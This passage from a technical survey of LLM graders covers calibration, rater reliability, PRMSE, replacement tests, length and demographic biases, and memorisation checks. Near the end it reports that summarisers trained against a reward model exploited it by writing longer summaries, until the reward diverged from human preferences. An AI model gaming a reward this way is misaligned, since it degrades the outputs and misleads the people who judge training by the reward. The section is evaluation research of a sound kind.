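One solution is to include extra texts from the rare levels and give each less weight in the fit, so that the weighted mix matches the true mix. This requires knowing the true mix. Corsi and colleagues note that theirs came from work students volunteered, which may differ from the full cohort's work.

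Scored examples in the prompt need a different kind of sample. *Autorubric* balances them across verdicts so that the model doesn't infer from them how common each verdict is. In a test on 819 decisions about university chemistry answers, five balanced examples raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. A balanced sample would be wrong for distribution matching because it would make the grader give every score equally often.

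Researchers can also put the expected mix of scores in the prompt. Corsi and colleagues did this in some prompts, for example by telling the model what share of students receive each class of degree. The best prompt for each of their three models included this information. The models still compressed the marks, so researchers would still need to fit an adjustment afterwards.

Choosing a prompt also uses up scored texts. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues tried 27 prompts with each of the three models on the 153 calibration essays. At one university, the best of the 81 combinations put 74.1% of essays in the right degree class and had a typical error of 5.8 marks, compared with 7.0 for giving every essay the average mark. They warn that these figures are optimistic, because they chose the combination and measured its performance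 on the same essays. The paper gives the sample size as "approximately 50 per institution", but the sizes in their follow-up paper imply 27, 92 and 34. The 74.1% probably comes from the sample of 27, since it matches 20 out of 27. In the follow-up, they chose one prompt per model for all three universities, because the best prompt for each university had proved unstable.

As with the models trained on DREsS, a random split that puts the same prompts in both the calibration and test sets can make a calibrated grader look better than it will be on new tasks. The fit can pick up patterns specific to those prompts, such as how strongly length correlates with score. Testing the grader on new topics requires keeping some prompts out of the calibration set entirely. Summaries have the same problem. SummEval, one of the datasets Subasic and colleagues used, has 16 summaries of each of 100 articles,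 so a random split of the summaries would put nearly every article in both sets.

The grader's bias can also differ between groups of writers. With the same short prompt, Kucia and colleagues needed 25 essays to detect Llama 3.1 70B's bias on organisation in DREsS_Std, where most of the writers were American school pupils, but 525 to detect it in the Korean classroom essays. By the formula, the bias was about 0.36 points in DREsS_Std and 0.08 in the Korean essays. A shift fitted on DREsS_Std would make the Korean students' scores less accurate.

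### What the error bars leave out

Hong and colleagues calculate their standard errors by resampling the held-out texts while keeping the fitted adjustment fixed. For RULERS on ASAP 2.0, the standard error is about 0.006. This measures how much QWK would vary with a different set of test essays, but not with a different sample of 200 calibration texts or a different LLM-written checklist.

Their own results suggest that the choice of calibration texts can matter more than the choice of test essays. Calibrated MTS on ASAP 2.0 had QWKs of 0.496, 0.495, 0.530 and 0.496 with 50, 100, 150 and 200 calibration texts. The rise at 150 disappears at 200, so more data can't explain it. The jump is about four times the published standard error of 0.008, and it probably came from a single changed entry in the conversion from old scores to new ones.

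Measuring this variation takes little computation, because the LLM has to grade each text only once. A computer can then repeat the fit on hundreds of calibration subsets in minutes. Resampling the held-out texts each time as well would give a standard error that covers variation from both the calibration texts and the held-out texts. Measuring variation between checklists takes more computation, since the LLM must grade all the texts again with each new checklist.

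Resampling should also keep related scores together. *Autorubric*'s 819 chemistry decisions include several about each student's answer, and misreading an answer could affect every decision about it. *Autorubric* therefore does not calculate a significance test that treats the decisions as independent. Summaries of the same Reddit post and essays on the same prompt are also related, and a standard error that ignores this will usually be too small.

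## Disagreement among human raters and the limit it sets

Human raters make errors, so even a flawless grader would not match their scores perfectly. The size of those errors limits how closely any grader can match the scores. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in human scores that comes from real differences between texts rather than rater noise.

### The highest possible agreement

Suppose each human score is the text's true score plus a random error, and different raters' errors are unrelated. The true score is the average the text would get from an unlimited number of raters. Suppose also that the human scores have a variance of 1, with 0.64 from the true scores and 0.36 from error. Their reliability is then 0.64.

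- **Two raters:** The true score is all that their scores have in common, so the covariance is 0.64. Both standard deviations are 1, so the correlation is also 0.64, the same as the reliability.
- **A perfect grader and one rater:** The grader gives every text its true score, so its scores have a standard deviation of 0.8. The covariance is again 0.64, and the correlation is 0.64 ÷ (0.8 × 1) = 0.80, the square root of the reliability.
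- **A perfect grader and the mean of two raters:** Averaging halves the error variance to 0.18, so the mean has a variance of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.906. The correlation is 0.64 ÷ (0.8 × 0.906) = 0.88.

The perfect grader's QWK would be 0.78 with one rater and 0.88 with the mean of two. Noise lowers an imperfect grader's correlation in the same proportion:

correlation with one rater = correlation with true scores × √reliability

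Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, simulated 10,000 responses with known true scores, 200 raters and 25 graders. Their near-perfect graders correlated at only 0.80 with raters who correlated at 0.65 with each other. The formula gives a limit of √0.65, or 0.81.

### Beating the raters' own agreement

In the worked example, each rater correlates at 0.80 with the true scores. A grader that correlates at 0.75 with the true scores would correlate at 0.75 × 0.88 = 0.66 with the mean of the two raters. This is higher than the correlation between the raters (0.64), even though each rater judges the texts more accurately than the grader does.

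A grader can appear to agree with human scores better than the raters agree with each other, and this apparent advantage grows as the raters become noisier. Loukina and colleagues compared the same simulated grader scores with the average of two raters, using raters of differing consistency. The grader's agreement with the average exceeded the raters' agreement with each other by about 0.05 when the raters were consistent and by about 0.30 when they were not.

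Comparing a grader with one rater at a time is fairer. A grader that still agrees with each rater better than the raters agree with each other predicts the true scores more closely than a rater does. But the true score is the average opinion of all possible raters, and a grader can predict that average without judging quality. Word count, for example, has no random rating error, and on ASAP 2.0 it correlates at 0.71 with the human scores, not far below the raters' agreement of 0.745 with each other.

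### The limit in each corpus

The table applies the formulas to each corpus, treating the published QWK between raters as a correlation.

| Corpus | Human scores per text | Agreement between raters | Perfect grader with one rater | Perfect grader with the mean of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ASAP, prompt 8 (lowest) | Two | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Original ASAP, prompt 4 (highest) | Two | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
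| ASAP 2.0 | One published score | 0.745 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| ASAP++ traits | One | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| DREsS classroom essays | One | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| SummHF ratings | No published agreement | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

On ASAP 2.0, the best model that Ormerod and Kehat trained had a QWK of 0.798. This could mean that the model outperforms a single human rater or only equals one, depending on how many ratings went into each published score. If each score is one person's rating, dividing 0.798 by 0.86 gives a correlation of about 0.92 with the true scores, higher than a single rater's 0.86. If each is the mean of two ratings, dividing by 0.92 gives 0.86, the same as a single rater's.

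Noise in the human scores explains much less of the weak results from prompting. Llama 3.1 70B's correlation with the ASAP 2.0 scores was about 0.61. Correcting for that noise raises it to at most 0.71, so most of the gap from a perfect correlation comes from the model's own scoring.

A low agreement figure is hard to interpret when the reliability of the human ratings is unknown. The best QWK on SummHF in Hong and colleagues' tests was 0.46. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.25, a perfect grader would correlate with them at 0.50, so 0.46 would be excellent. If the labelers' errors had a standard deviation of one point, reliability would be about 0.67 and a perfect grader would correlate at 0.82, so 0.46 would be poor.

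A high figure is more informative, because a grader's correlation with the human scores cannot exceed the square root of their reliability, apart from sampling error. The Llama model trained on all three parts of DREsS had a total QWK of 0.691. Its correlation was at least that high, so the reliability of the instructors' totals should be at least 0.691², or 0.48. This assumes that the model predicted the quality of the essays and not the instructors' grading habits.

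### Noise, severity and real disagreement

Raters can disagree because of random error, because some are stricter than others, or because they value different things. The formulas above cover only random error, such as a teacher giving the same essay a 3 on Monday and a 4 on Friday. Averaging more ratings gradually removes this error.

Some teachers are consistently stricter than others. If the same two teachers grade every essay, a strict one lowers every essay's average score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. If each teacher grades a different class, as in DREsS, a teacher's severity raises or lowers the whole class's scores. A second rating from another teacher would reduce this effect, but having the same teacher reread the essays would not.

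Adding more raters does not remove real disagreement about a text. Suppose half of all teachers care mostly about argument and half mostly about language. The first group gives a well-argued essay full of grammatical errors a 5, and the second gives it a 3. With 100 raters, the average is very close to 4. A grader that gives the essay a 4 therefore agrees with the average but differs from every rater by a point.

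In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that an average hid disagreement in real data. They tested whether LLMs could replace a human rater in judging the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed against the whole pool of raters, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

### Estimating agreement with the true scores

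Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) measures how much better a grader predicts the true scores than giving every text the average would. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement. No one can observe a text's true score, but two ratings per text are enough to estimate how much error the ratings contain. If every text has two ratings, the calculation has four steps:

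1. Rater error variance = half the average squared difference between the two ratings.
2. True score variance = variance of the two-rater means − half the rater error variance.
3. Grader's squared error = average squared difference between the grader's score and the two-rater mean − half the rater error variance.
4. PRMSE = 1 − grader's squared error ÷ true score variance.

In the example, the rater error variance is 0.36 and the true score variance is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. If a grader's average squared difference from the two-rater mean is 0.34, its estimated error is 0.34 − 0.18 = 0.16, and PRMSE is 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.64 = 0.75. Without the correction for rater noise, the result would be 1 − 0.34 ÷ 0.82, or 0.59.

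In the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, the uncorrected figure for one grader ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the raters, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, near the correct value of 0.80. PRMSE also ranked the simulated graders correctly when each was scored against different raters. Ranking them instead by how far they fell short of human agreement put some near-perfect graders below mediocre ones.

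To estimate PRMSE, Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 texts with two ratings each, though 500 may be enough if the raters correlate above 0.65. The double-scored texts must be a random sample of the corpus, but the rest can have one rating each. With noisy raters and only 100 double-scored texts, some estimates were near 1.6, although the true value cannot exceed 1. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), which applies PRMSE to AI graders of schoolwork, also notes that the measure requires more than one human score.

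PRMSE assumes that raters' errors average zero and don't depend on the text's quality, and that raters score a random mix of texts. In DREsS, each instructor graded their own students, which breaks the last assumption. PRMSE also counts any preference that all the raters share as part of the true score.

PRMSE can be approximated from a published reliability when there is no second set of ratings. A note by Casabianca and colleagues implies that PRMSE equals the uncorrected reduction in squared error divided by the reliability. The table gives rough estimates for ASAP 2.0, where the reliability is 0.745 for one rating and about 0.85 for the mean of two.

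| Grader | QWK | PRMSE if the human score is one rating | PRMSE if it is the mean of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, full rubric | 0.601 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| RULERS with GPT-4o-mini | 0.708 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Best model trained on the corpus | 0.798 | At least 0.80 | At least 0.70 |

The RULERS estimate assumes distribution matching gave the RULERS scores the same mean and spread as the human scores. Plain regression would give a higher PRMSE. The last row assumes that the trained model has no severity bias and that its scores are no more spread out than human scores.

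### Operational thresholds

Three widely used rules for approving a scoring engine come from a 2012 paper by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. Rater noise affects two of them in opposite ways. One requires a QWK or correlation of at least 0.70 between the engine's scores and human scores, and the other requires the engine's QWK with a human to be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans. The table shows how closely a grader's scores must correlate with the true scores to pass each of these two rules, assuming the grader's scores have the same mean and spread as the human scores.

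| Correlation between raters | Perfect grader with one rater | Needed to reach 0.70 | Needed to stay within 0.10 of the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.63 | Impossible | 0.47 |
| 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

When human raters are very noisy, even a perfect grader fails the 0.70 rule, and a poor grader can pass the comparison with human agreement. Requiring a grader to pass both rules protects against approving a poor one, but it can still lead to a good grader being rejected.

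RULERS passes both rules on ASAP 2.0, since 0.708 is above 0.70 and within 0.10 of 0.745. Yet its estimated PRMSE is well below 0.70, the minimum Casabianca and colleagues suggest unless there is other evidence for the scores. They took one question from an English test with 11,532 test-takers and added noise to the machine's scores. In their shortest version of the test, where this question supplied 8.7% of the points, reducing its PRMSE from 0.99 to 0.46 increased the typical gap between results with human and machine scoring from 7.9 to 16.7 points, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 72. The effect grew with the question's share of the points. A teacher who bases a whole grade on one machine-scored essay should therefore want a PRMSE well above 0.70.

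### Replacing a human rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether an LLM grader is as good as another person, which PRMSE does not measure directly. The test uses at least three human raters and 50 to 100 texts. It leaves out one rater at a time and compares both that rater and the LLM with the remaining raters.

Suppose three teachers give an essay 3, 4 and 5, and the LLM gives it a 4. If the first teacher is left out, the remaining scores are 4 and 5. The LLM's root-mean-square distance from them is 0.71 points and the first teacher's is 1.58, so the LLM wins. Leaving out the second teacher produces a tie, which counts as a win for both, and leaving out the third gives the LLM another win.

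For each teacher, the researcher calculates how often the LLM wins and how often the teacher wins. A statistical test checks whether the LLM's rate is higher than the teacher's rate minus an allowance for the lower cost of using an LLM. The allowance is 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for trained raters and 10 for crowd workers. The LLM passes if it meets this threshold for at least half the raters, after a correction for running several tests. An LLM compared with experts can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than they are.

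Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets, including SummEval, in which three experts had rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four traits. No model passed on SummEval when the prompt contained only instructions. With four scored examples added to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat more than half of the experts on average, in repeated tests with 100 ratings each.

The SummEval results also show a weakness of the win rate. Mistral's scores correlated at only 0.12 with the experts' scores, yet it had the highest average win rate, 0.62. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 and a win rate of 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an uneven distribution of scores. A model that usually gives the most common score will often be as close to the experts as another expert is, even if its scores don't reflect differences between the summaries.

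The researcher must also know who gave each score, and many datasets omit this. The newer test by Omar and colleagues needs only three ratings per text, from any raters. It repeatedly draws three ratings for each text, replaces one with the LLM's, and compares agreement before and after the swap. By default, the LLM passes if the increase in disagreement is clearly less than 10%. On SummEval, agreement among the human raters was 0.60. It rose to 0.65 when Gemini 3.1 Pro was swapped in and fell to 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B.

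Across 20 datasets, LLMs passed the test in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt and in 95 with each model's best prompt. About 100 texts were often enough. In one image dataset with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because in their simulations random scores could pass when agreement was below 0.1. No test of this kind can detect errors that the LLM and the raters share.

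Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, check instead whether a model's kappa falls within the human range. Three experts and 54 LLMs scored 1,994 answers to questions as wrong, partly right or right. A model first had to correlate at 0.80 or more with the experts' average score, and 36 did. The researchers then calculated

z = (model's average kappa with the experts − average kappa between experts) ÷ standard deviation of the kappas between experts

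A model is classed as human-like if z is between −1 and 1, and as "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Twenty-three models were human-like and four were super-consistent.

Three experts give only three pairwise kappas, and the standard deviation of three values is a poor measure of the human range. If the three happened to be almost equal, a trivial difference would disqualify a model. The published results also don't fit the formula. The average kappa between experts is 0.801, yet a Qwen model with a kappa of 0.780 has a z of −0.04 and a Mixtral model with 0.813 has a z of 1.45. Those results imply a human average of about 0.78. Han and colleagues say that the human average varies with the model in the group, but their formula for it uses only pairs of humans. The classification is therefore doubtful for models near the boundaries.

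The 0.80 requirement also wouldn't work for noisier scores, because if their reliability is below 0.64, even a perfect grader can't reach 0.80 agreement with a single rater.

### What the released scores allow

Most of these checks need more human scores than the three main corpora supply.

| Method | Human scores needed | ASAP 2.0 | DREsS classroom essays | SummHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMSE | Two per text on 500 to 1,000 texts | Rough estimate from published agreement | No | Only with enough repeated ratings |
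| Operational thresholds | One per text, plus agreement between raters | All three | Two of three | Two of three |
| Alternative annotator test | At least three identified raters on 50 to 100 texts | No | No | Only with enough repeated ratings |
| Test by Omar and colleagues | Three per text on about 100 texts | No | No | Only with enough repeated ratings |
| Judge's Verdict | Three raters who score the same texts | No | No | Only with enough repeated ratings |

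Stiennon and colleagues' agreement figure for news summaries suggests that more than one labeler rated some of them. A researcher could search the SummHF release for summaries that appear more than once, but would need enough of them for the chosen method. The original ASAP has two ratings for nearly every essay, so PRMSE can be computed separately for each prompt.

Researchers would need new ratings for only part of each corpus. Three teachers scoring the same 100 DREsS essays would produce enough data for the alternative annotator test. A second rating of 500 to 1,000 randomly chosen ASAP 2.0 essays would let researchers compute a proper PRMSE, provided they also knew whether the published scores came from one rater or two.

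### Which texts are hard to judge

An LLM and a group of people can agree fairly well on average, even if the texts that are hard for the LLM to rate differ from those that are hard for people. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters. The models rated the SummEval summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Three experts and five crowd workers provided the human scores.

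The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which separates the quality of a summary from the strictness of its raters. For any two neighbouring scores, it sets

log(probability of the higher score ÷ probability of the lower) = summary quality − rater severity − trait severity − threshold

Trait severity accounts for high scores being rarer on some traits than on others. The threshold accounts for some steps on the scale, such as from 4 to 5, being harder than others.

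The fitted model predicts the score each rater will give each summary on each trait. The *residual hardness* is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual scores. If the model predicts 4.2 from one rater and 3.6 from another, but they give 5 and 2, the differences are 0.8 and 1.6 and the residual hardness is 1.2. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to the human and LLM scores.

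The human raters' and models' estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but their hardness values for each summary and trait had a rank correlation of only 0.09. When the comparison included only the experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for hardness. Crowd workers and weak models therefore don't explain the low correlation for hardness.

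The table shows how often each trait was hard to judge, meaning that its hardness was above the group's overall median.

| Trait | Hard for people | Hard for LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Cong and colleagues suggest that consistency is hard for LLMs to judge because they must check each claim against the article, while people apply more varied standards to coherence. They also tried to predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for LLMs, using features such as word choice, length and the number of digits. Given one such case and one other, their predictor ranked the two correctly 63% of the time, which is better than chance but too weak to decide reliably which summaries a person should check.

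The near-zero correlation for hardness probably overstates the difference between people and LLMs. Each hardness value is noisy because it comes from only a few ratings, three in the expert-only comparison. If both sets of hardness values had a reliability of 0.3, they could correlate at no more than 0.3 even if people and LLMs found the same cases hard. Cong and colleagues report high reliability for the quality estimates (0.86 for people and 0.95 for LLMs) but do not report reliability for hardness.

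Hardness can also reflect uneven quality across traits. The Rasch model assigns each summary one quality for all four traits, so a fluent summary full of false claims will miss its predicted consistency score even if every rater gives it a 1. This may matter more for the LLMs. The rank correlations between hardness and a weighted measure of rater agreement were −0.83 to −0.87 among people, but only −0.37 to −0.62 among the LLMs. Some of the summaries that count as hard for LLMs may therefore be ones to which the models gave largely similar scores.

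## What agreement with these scores does not show

A high QWK shows that a grader's scores were close to one set of human scores on one set of texts. Schools and developers usually want more than that, including *construct validity*, which means that the score measures the intended quality rather than something correlated with it, such as length. They also want the grader to be fair and to work on new texts.

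### Counting words

Kucia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between word count and the human scores on ASAP 2.0, so a program that only counted words should reach a QWK of about 0.7 after distribution matching. RULERS, Hong and colleagues' calibrated grader, reached a similar QWK, between 0.683 and 0.718.

The length-only figure is an estimate. Converting word counts to six whole-number scores would lower it slightly, while a curved relationship between length and score could raise it. Kucia and colleagues don't report a QWK for length alone. Neither does *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring* (Jeon and Strube, 2021), but it reports that the correlation between length and score averages 0.70 across the prompts of the original ASAP and 0.59 on TOEFL essays. Counting words should therefore also reach a QWK of about 0.7 on the original ASAP if word counts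 are matched to human scores separately for each prompt. GPT-5.5 got 0.562 there, but it was only prompted and had no human scores to match.

High agreement on either ASAP corpus is weak evidence that a grader applies the rubric, unless the grader matches the human scores clearly better than a word count does. DREsS is a better test in this respect because its scores correlate with length at only 0.37, well below the QWK of 0.529 that RULERS reached with GPT-4o-mini.

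Llama 3.1 70B's scores on ASAP 2.0 correlate with length at 0.47, and the human scores at 0.71. Kucia and colleagues conclude that the model follows the rubric's content criteria more strictly than people, who tend to confuse length with quality. But scores with more error in them correlate less with everything, including length. Llama's scores correlate with the human scores at about 0.61. If they were related to length only through what they share with the human scores, their correlation with length would be 0.61 × 0.71, or 0.43. Allowing for rater noise raises that to between 0.5 and 0.6, so 0.47 is unremarkable. On ELLIPSE, Llama's scores correlate with length at 0.33 and the human scores at only 0.18, so the model seems to reward length more than people do on that dataset.

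Llama's scores do contain information that a word count lacks. The three ASAP 2.0 correlations imply that, among essays of equal length, its scores would still correlate with the human scores at about 0.44. The best weighted sum of Llama's score and the word count would have a correlation R with the human scores, where

R² = (0.61² + 0.71² − 2 × 0.61 × 0.71 × 0.47) ÷ (1 − 0.47²) = 0.60

That makes R about 0.78. After matching, this simple combination might beat RULERS, which also uses length, and come close to the models that Ormerod and Kehat trained on the human scores. Anyone with the essays and Llama's scores could check this in minutes.

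A pupil who develops three reasons will usually write more than a pupil who states one, and a rubric that rewards development should favour the longer essay, so Jeon and Strube go too far in calling length irrelevant to writing proficiency. But a grader that relies on length will also reward a pupil who repeats the same reason three times.

Jeon and Strube tested how much trained models gain from length by altering a simple neural network that produces a set of numbers for each word and averages them over the essay. Averaging removes most of the information about length, so they instead divided each essay's total by the average essay length for the prompt, which gave shorter essays smaller values. The network's mean QWK on the original ASAP rose from 0.736 to 0.766, about the same as that of more complicated networks.

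Most of that gain came from prompt 8, where QWK rose from 0.536 to 0.706. But prompt 8 is the only prompt where Jeon and Strube found a fairly low correlation between length and score, so something besides length may have contributed. The same change made almost no difference to XLNet, a stronger pretrained model, or to accuracy on TOEFL essays.

### Other surface features

Corsi and colleagues looked beyond length in their study of British psychology assignments, measuring 33 features of each text, including vocabulary, readability and errors. Together with the university, these features explained 11.1% of the variance in the human marks, but 32% to 36.5% in the individual models' marks. The figure for the models' averaged marks was 38.5%, partly because averaging removes noise.

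Noise in the human marks probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The lowest published correlation between markers of UK psychology degrees is about 0.47. If reliability were that low, the features would explain 0.111 ÷ 0.47, or 24%, of the reliable variance in the human marks, which is still less than they explain for any of the models. The models therefore seem to depend more on the surface of the writing than the human markers do, although the pattern was much weaker at Nottingham than at the other two universities.

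Corsi and colleagues also report that sentence complexity and readability affected the machine marks but not the human ones. The evidence for this is weaker, because the estimated effect on the human marks was 0.01 points with a standard error of 0.17, and its 95% interval just includes the 0.34-point effect they found on the machine marks.

A grader can also agree with people on several traits without judging them separately. Raters often let a general impression influence every trait score, which is called a halo effect. On the narrative prompts of the original ASAP, Sunkavalli found no LLM with a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. In a separate test on Brazilian essays, scoring each trait in its own request roughly halved the effect in the cheaper models. A teacher who wants to know whether a student's organisation is worse than their grammar should therefore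 check how well the grader reproduces the difference between human scores for the two traits.

### Comparing written reasons

Two raters can give an essay the same score for different reasons. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compares the explanations behind LLM and human scores. The data were 30 emails that American college students had written in Chinese for an exam task scored from 0 to 6. Seven LLMs scored the emails after seeing examples and explained their scores. Two certified raters also scored the emails, but explanations were available from only one of them.

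The researchers converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity between the human rater's list and the model's. A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarities below cover only emails where the model and the rater gave the same score.

| Model | QWK with the rater | Average similarity of explanations |
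|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.865 | 0.452 |
| GPT-4 | 0.827 | 0.433 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.804 | 0.574 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.716 | 0.451 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.657 | 0.597 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.632 | 0.460 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.436 | 0.446 |

GPT-4o had the highest score agreement but only middling explanation similarity, while o1 had the most similar explanations but much lower score agreement. Across the seven models, the correlation between score agreement and explanation similarity is about 0.06.

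Hua and colleagues' figures mostly contradict their conclusion that explanations were consistently more similar when the scores matched. For five of the six models with more than one email in the comparison, average similarity was higher when the model missed the rater's score by one point than when it matched. Claude's average, for example, was 0.574 when the scores matched and 0.622 when they were one point apart.

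The measure of similarity is crude, so these results don't show that the models reasoned badly. Before comparing the explanations, the researchers deleted Chinese characters, which would remove any quotations from the emails. They also deleted common function words using a standard list that includes "not", so "the ideas are connected" and "the ideas are not connected" look the same. There is also no second human's explanation to show how similar two people's reasons usually are. Even a perfect match in wording wouldn't prove that the stated reasons determined the model's score.

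Changing the essay is a more direct test. If a researcher replaces the evidence in an argument with the same number of words of filler, a grader that applies a rubric requiring evidence should lower the score.

### Bias against a group

A grader can be seriously biased against a small group with almost no effect on its overall QWK. Suppose 10% of pupils are still learning English, and their human scores have the same average and spread as everyone else's, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The grader's scores also have that average and spread, and their correlation with the human scores is 0.8, so QWK is 0.80. If the grader then takes half a point off every English learner's essay, QWK falls only to 0.79.

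*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* checks for this bias with 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from native speakers of each of 11 languages. The grader was Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, fine-tuned on 480 other essays. The human scores are public only as three bands (low, medium and high), and the grader's QWK on those bands was 0.702.

Within every band, the grader gave higher scores to essays by speakers of European languages than to those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average gap was 0.33 points for medium-band essays, 0.30 for high-band essays and 0.21 for low-band essays. Among essays that people had placed in the high band, the grader agreed on 86% of those by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

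Calculating QWK separately for each language would not have revealed the problem. Korean speakers had the second-highest QWK, 0.703, although the grader's scores for them were among the lowest relative to their human bands. German speakers had the lowest QWK, 0.531, but received the most favourable scores. Human raters had placed 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band, and a narrow spread of scores lowers QWK. A fairness check should measure each group's severity bias as well as its QWK.

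The gap may not be unfair, because each band covers a range of quality and German speakers' essays in the high band could be better than Japanese speakers' essays in the same band. The paper leaves the question open, but its figures make this explanation quite plausible. Across the 11 languages, the share of a group's essays that people placed in the high band has a correlation of 0.94 with how favourably the grader scored the group. We would expect this if groups with more high-band essays also had better essays within each band. But a grader that favoured the features of stronger groups' writing would produce the same pattern, and only finer human scores could separate the two explanations. The uneven mix of languages in the fine-tuning essays doesn't seem to be the cause, because Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of them, yet the grader scored Korean speakers low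 and Spanish speakers high.

A model might also recognise something about the writer from the text. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tests whether an LLM can infer a writer's first-language background and whether its scoring errors depend on the answer. Its errors were larger for non-native writers than for native writers when it guessed correctly, and smaller when it didn't. This doesn't show that recognition caused the errors, because the essays that most clearly reveal a non-native writer probably differ in quality too. None of this is visible in the overall QWK of 0.629. Pooling the essay sets probably inflated that figure, since the QWK on each separate set was lower, ranging from 0.456 to 0.606.

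Researchers can test a grader for demographic bias on ASAP 2.0 but not on the original ASAP, which lacks demographic data. A grader with no bias relative to the human scores could still be unfair, because it would reproduce any bias the raters had.

### Essays the model has already seen

The original ASAP essays and their scores have been public since 2012, so they may well be in the training data of current models. A grader that had memorized the scores would agree with them even if it scored new essays poorly.

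Sunkavalli tested whether 11 models had memorised essays. Each model was given the first 150 words of up to 50 ASAP essays and asked to continue them. Sunkavalli measured how much of the real text each continuation reproduced, then compared this with the same test on newly generated essays, which the models could not have seen. The warning threshold was three standard deviations above the result for the new essays, and no model crossed it on ASAP or the Brazilian essays.

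Sunkavalli describes these tests as weak, and they don't cover scores. A model could have learned that an essay got an 8 without being able to recite the essay. It could also have learned general facts about the corpus, such as which scores are common on each prompt. The organisers replaced names in the essays with placeholders, and a model might recognise the corpus from these even when it doesn't remember the essay.

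The poor results of prompted graders are better evidence against memorised scores. On ASAP's prompt 1, about computers, none of the prompted models in the Alibaba Cloud comparison had a QWK above 0.29. A model that remembered and used many of the published scores would have done far better. This argument can't rule out memorisation in a grader that reaches high agreement, which is when the question matters. The clearest test for such a grader would be to collect new essays on the same prompts, have people score them with the same rubric and see whether the grader's agreement with those scores is lower.

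### Using the scores to train a model

When developers use a grader's scores as a reward, the model they are training changes what the grader has to judge. Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect with an early version of the reward model that they had trained on labelers' choices between summaries. The reward for a summary was

reward = reward model's score − β × log(probability of the summary under the new model ÷ probability under the original model)

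The second term penalises the summariser for moving away from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty. The researchers trained a series of summarisers with different values of β, and labelers compared their summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

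A grader can rank some summaries as people do and rank others in the opposite order. Suppose it adds a point for every detail, while people like the first three details but find each later one a distraction. The grader and the people will rank summaries with up to three details the same way. But a model trained on the grader's scores will keep adding details, and each one after the third will raise its reward and make the summary worse.

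SummHF's final reward models had a preference for length that overall agreement with labelers does not reveal and that training could exploit. The larger model agreed with labelers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, almost the same as the labelers' 66.9% agreement with each other, although its training data contained only Reddit posts. It also nearly always preferred an original summary to a version with people's roles swapped. But when labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, the model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

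The summarisers learned to write longer summaries. After the researchers controlled for length, people preferred the larger model's summary to the human-written one in around 65% of comparisons, down about 5 percentage points. So most of the improvement was real, at least at the amount of optimisation they chose.

ROUGE, an older automatic measure based on word overlap with a human-written summary, agreed with labelers less often as the summaries improved. It agreed with them on about 57% of pairs from the models trained by imitation, but on only about 50%, which is chance, of pairs from the model trained on human feedback. The reward models agreed with labelers on 62% of those pairs. A developer who trains on a grader's scores should therefore keep collecting human judgements of the new outputs, because the grader's agreement with people can fall as training changes the outputs.

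### Other institutions and other tasks

Corsi and colleagues tested whether agreement carries over between universities that teach the same subject. They used the same three models at each university, with one fixed prompt design per model. These are the QWKs on the test assignments.

| Grader | Cambridge | Manchester Metropolitan | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.493 | 0.334 | 0.409 |
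| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.484 | 0.318 | 0.378 |
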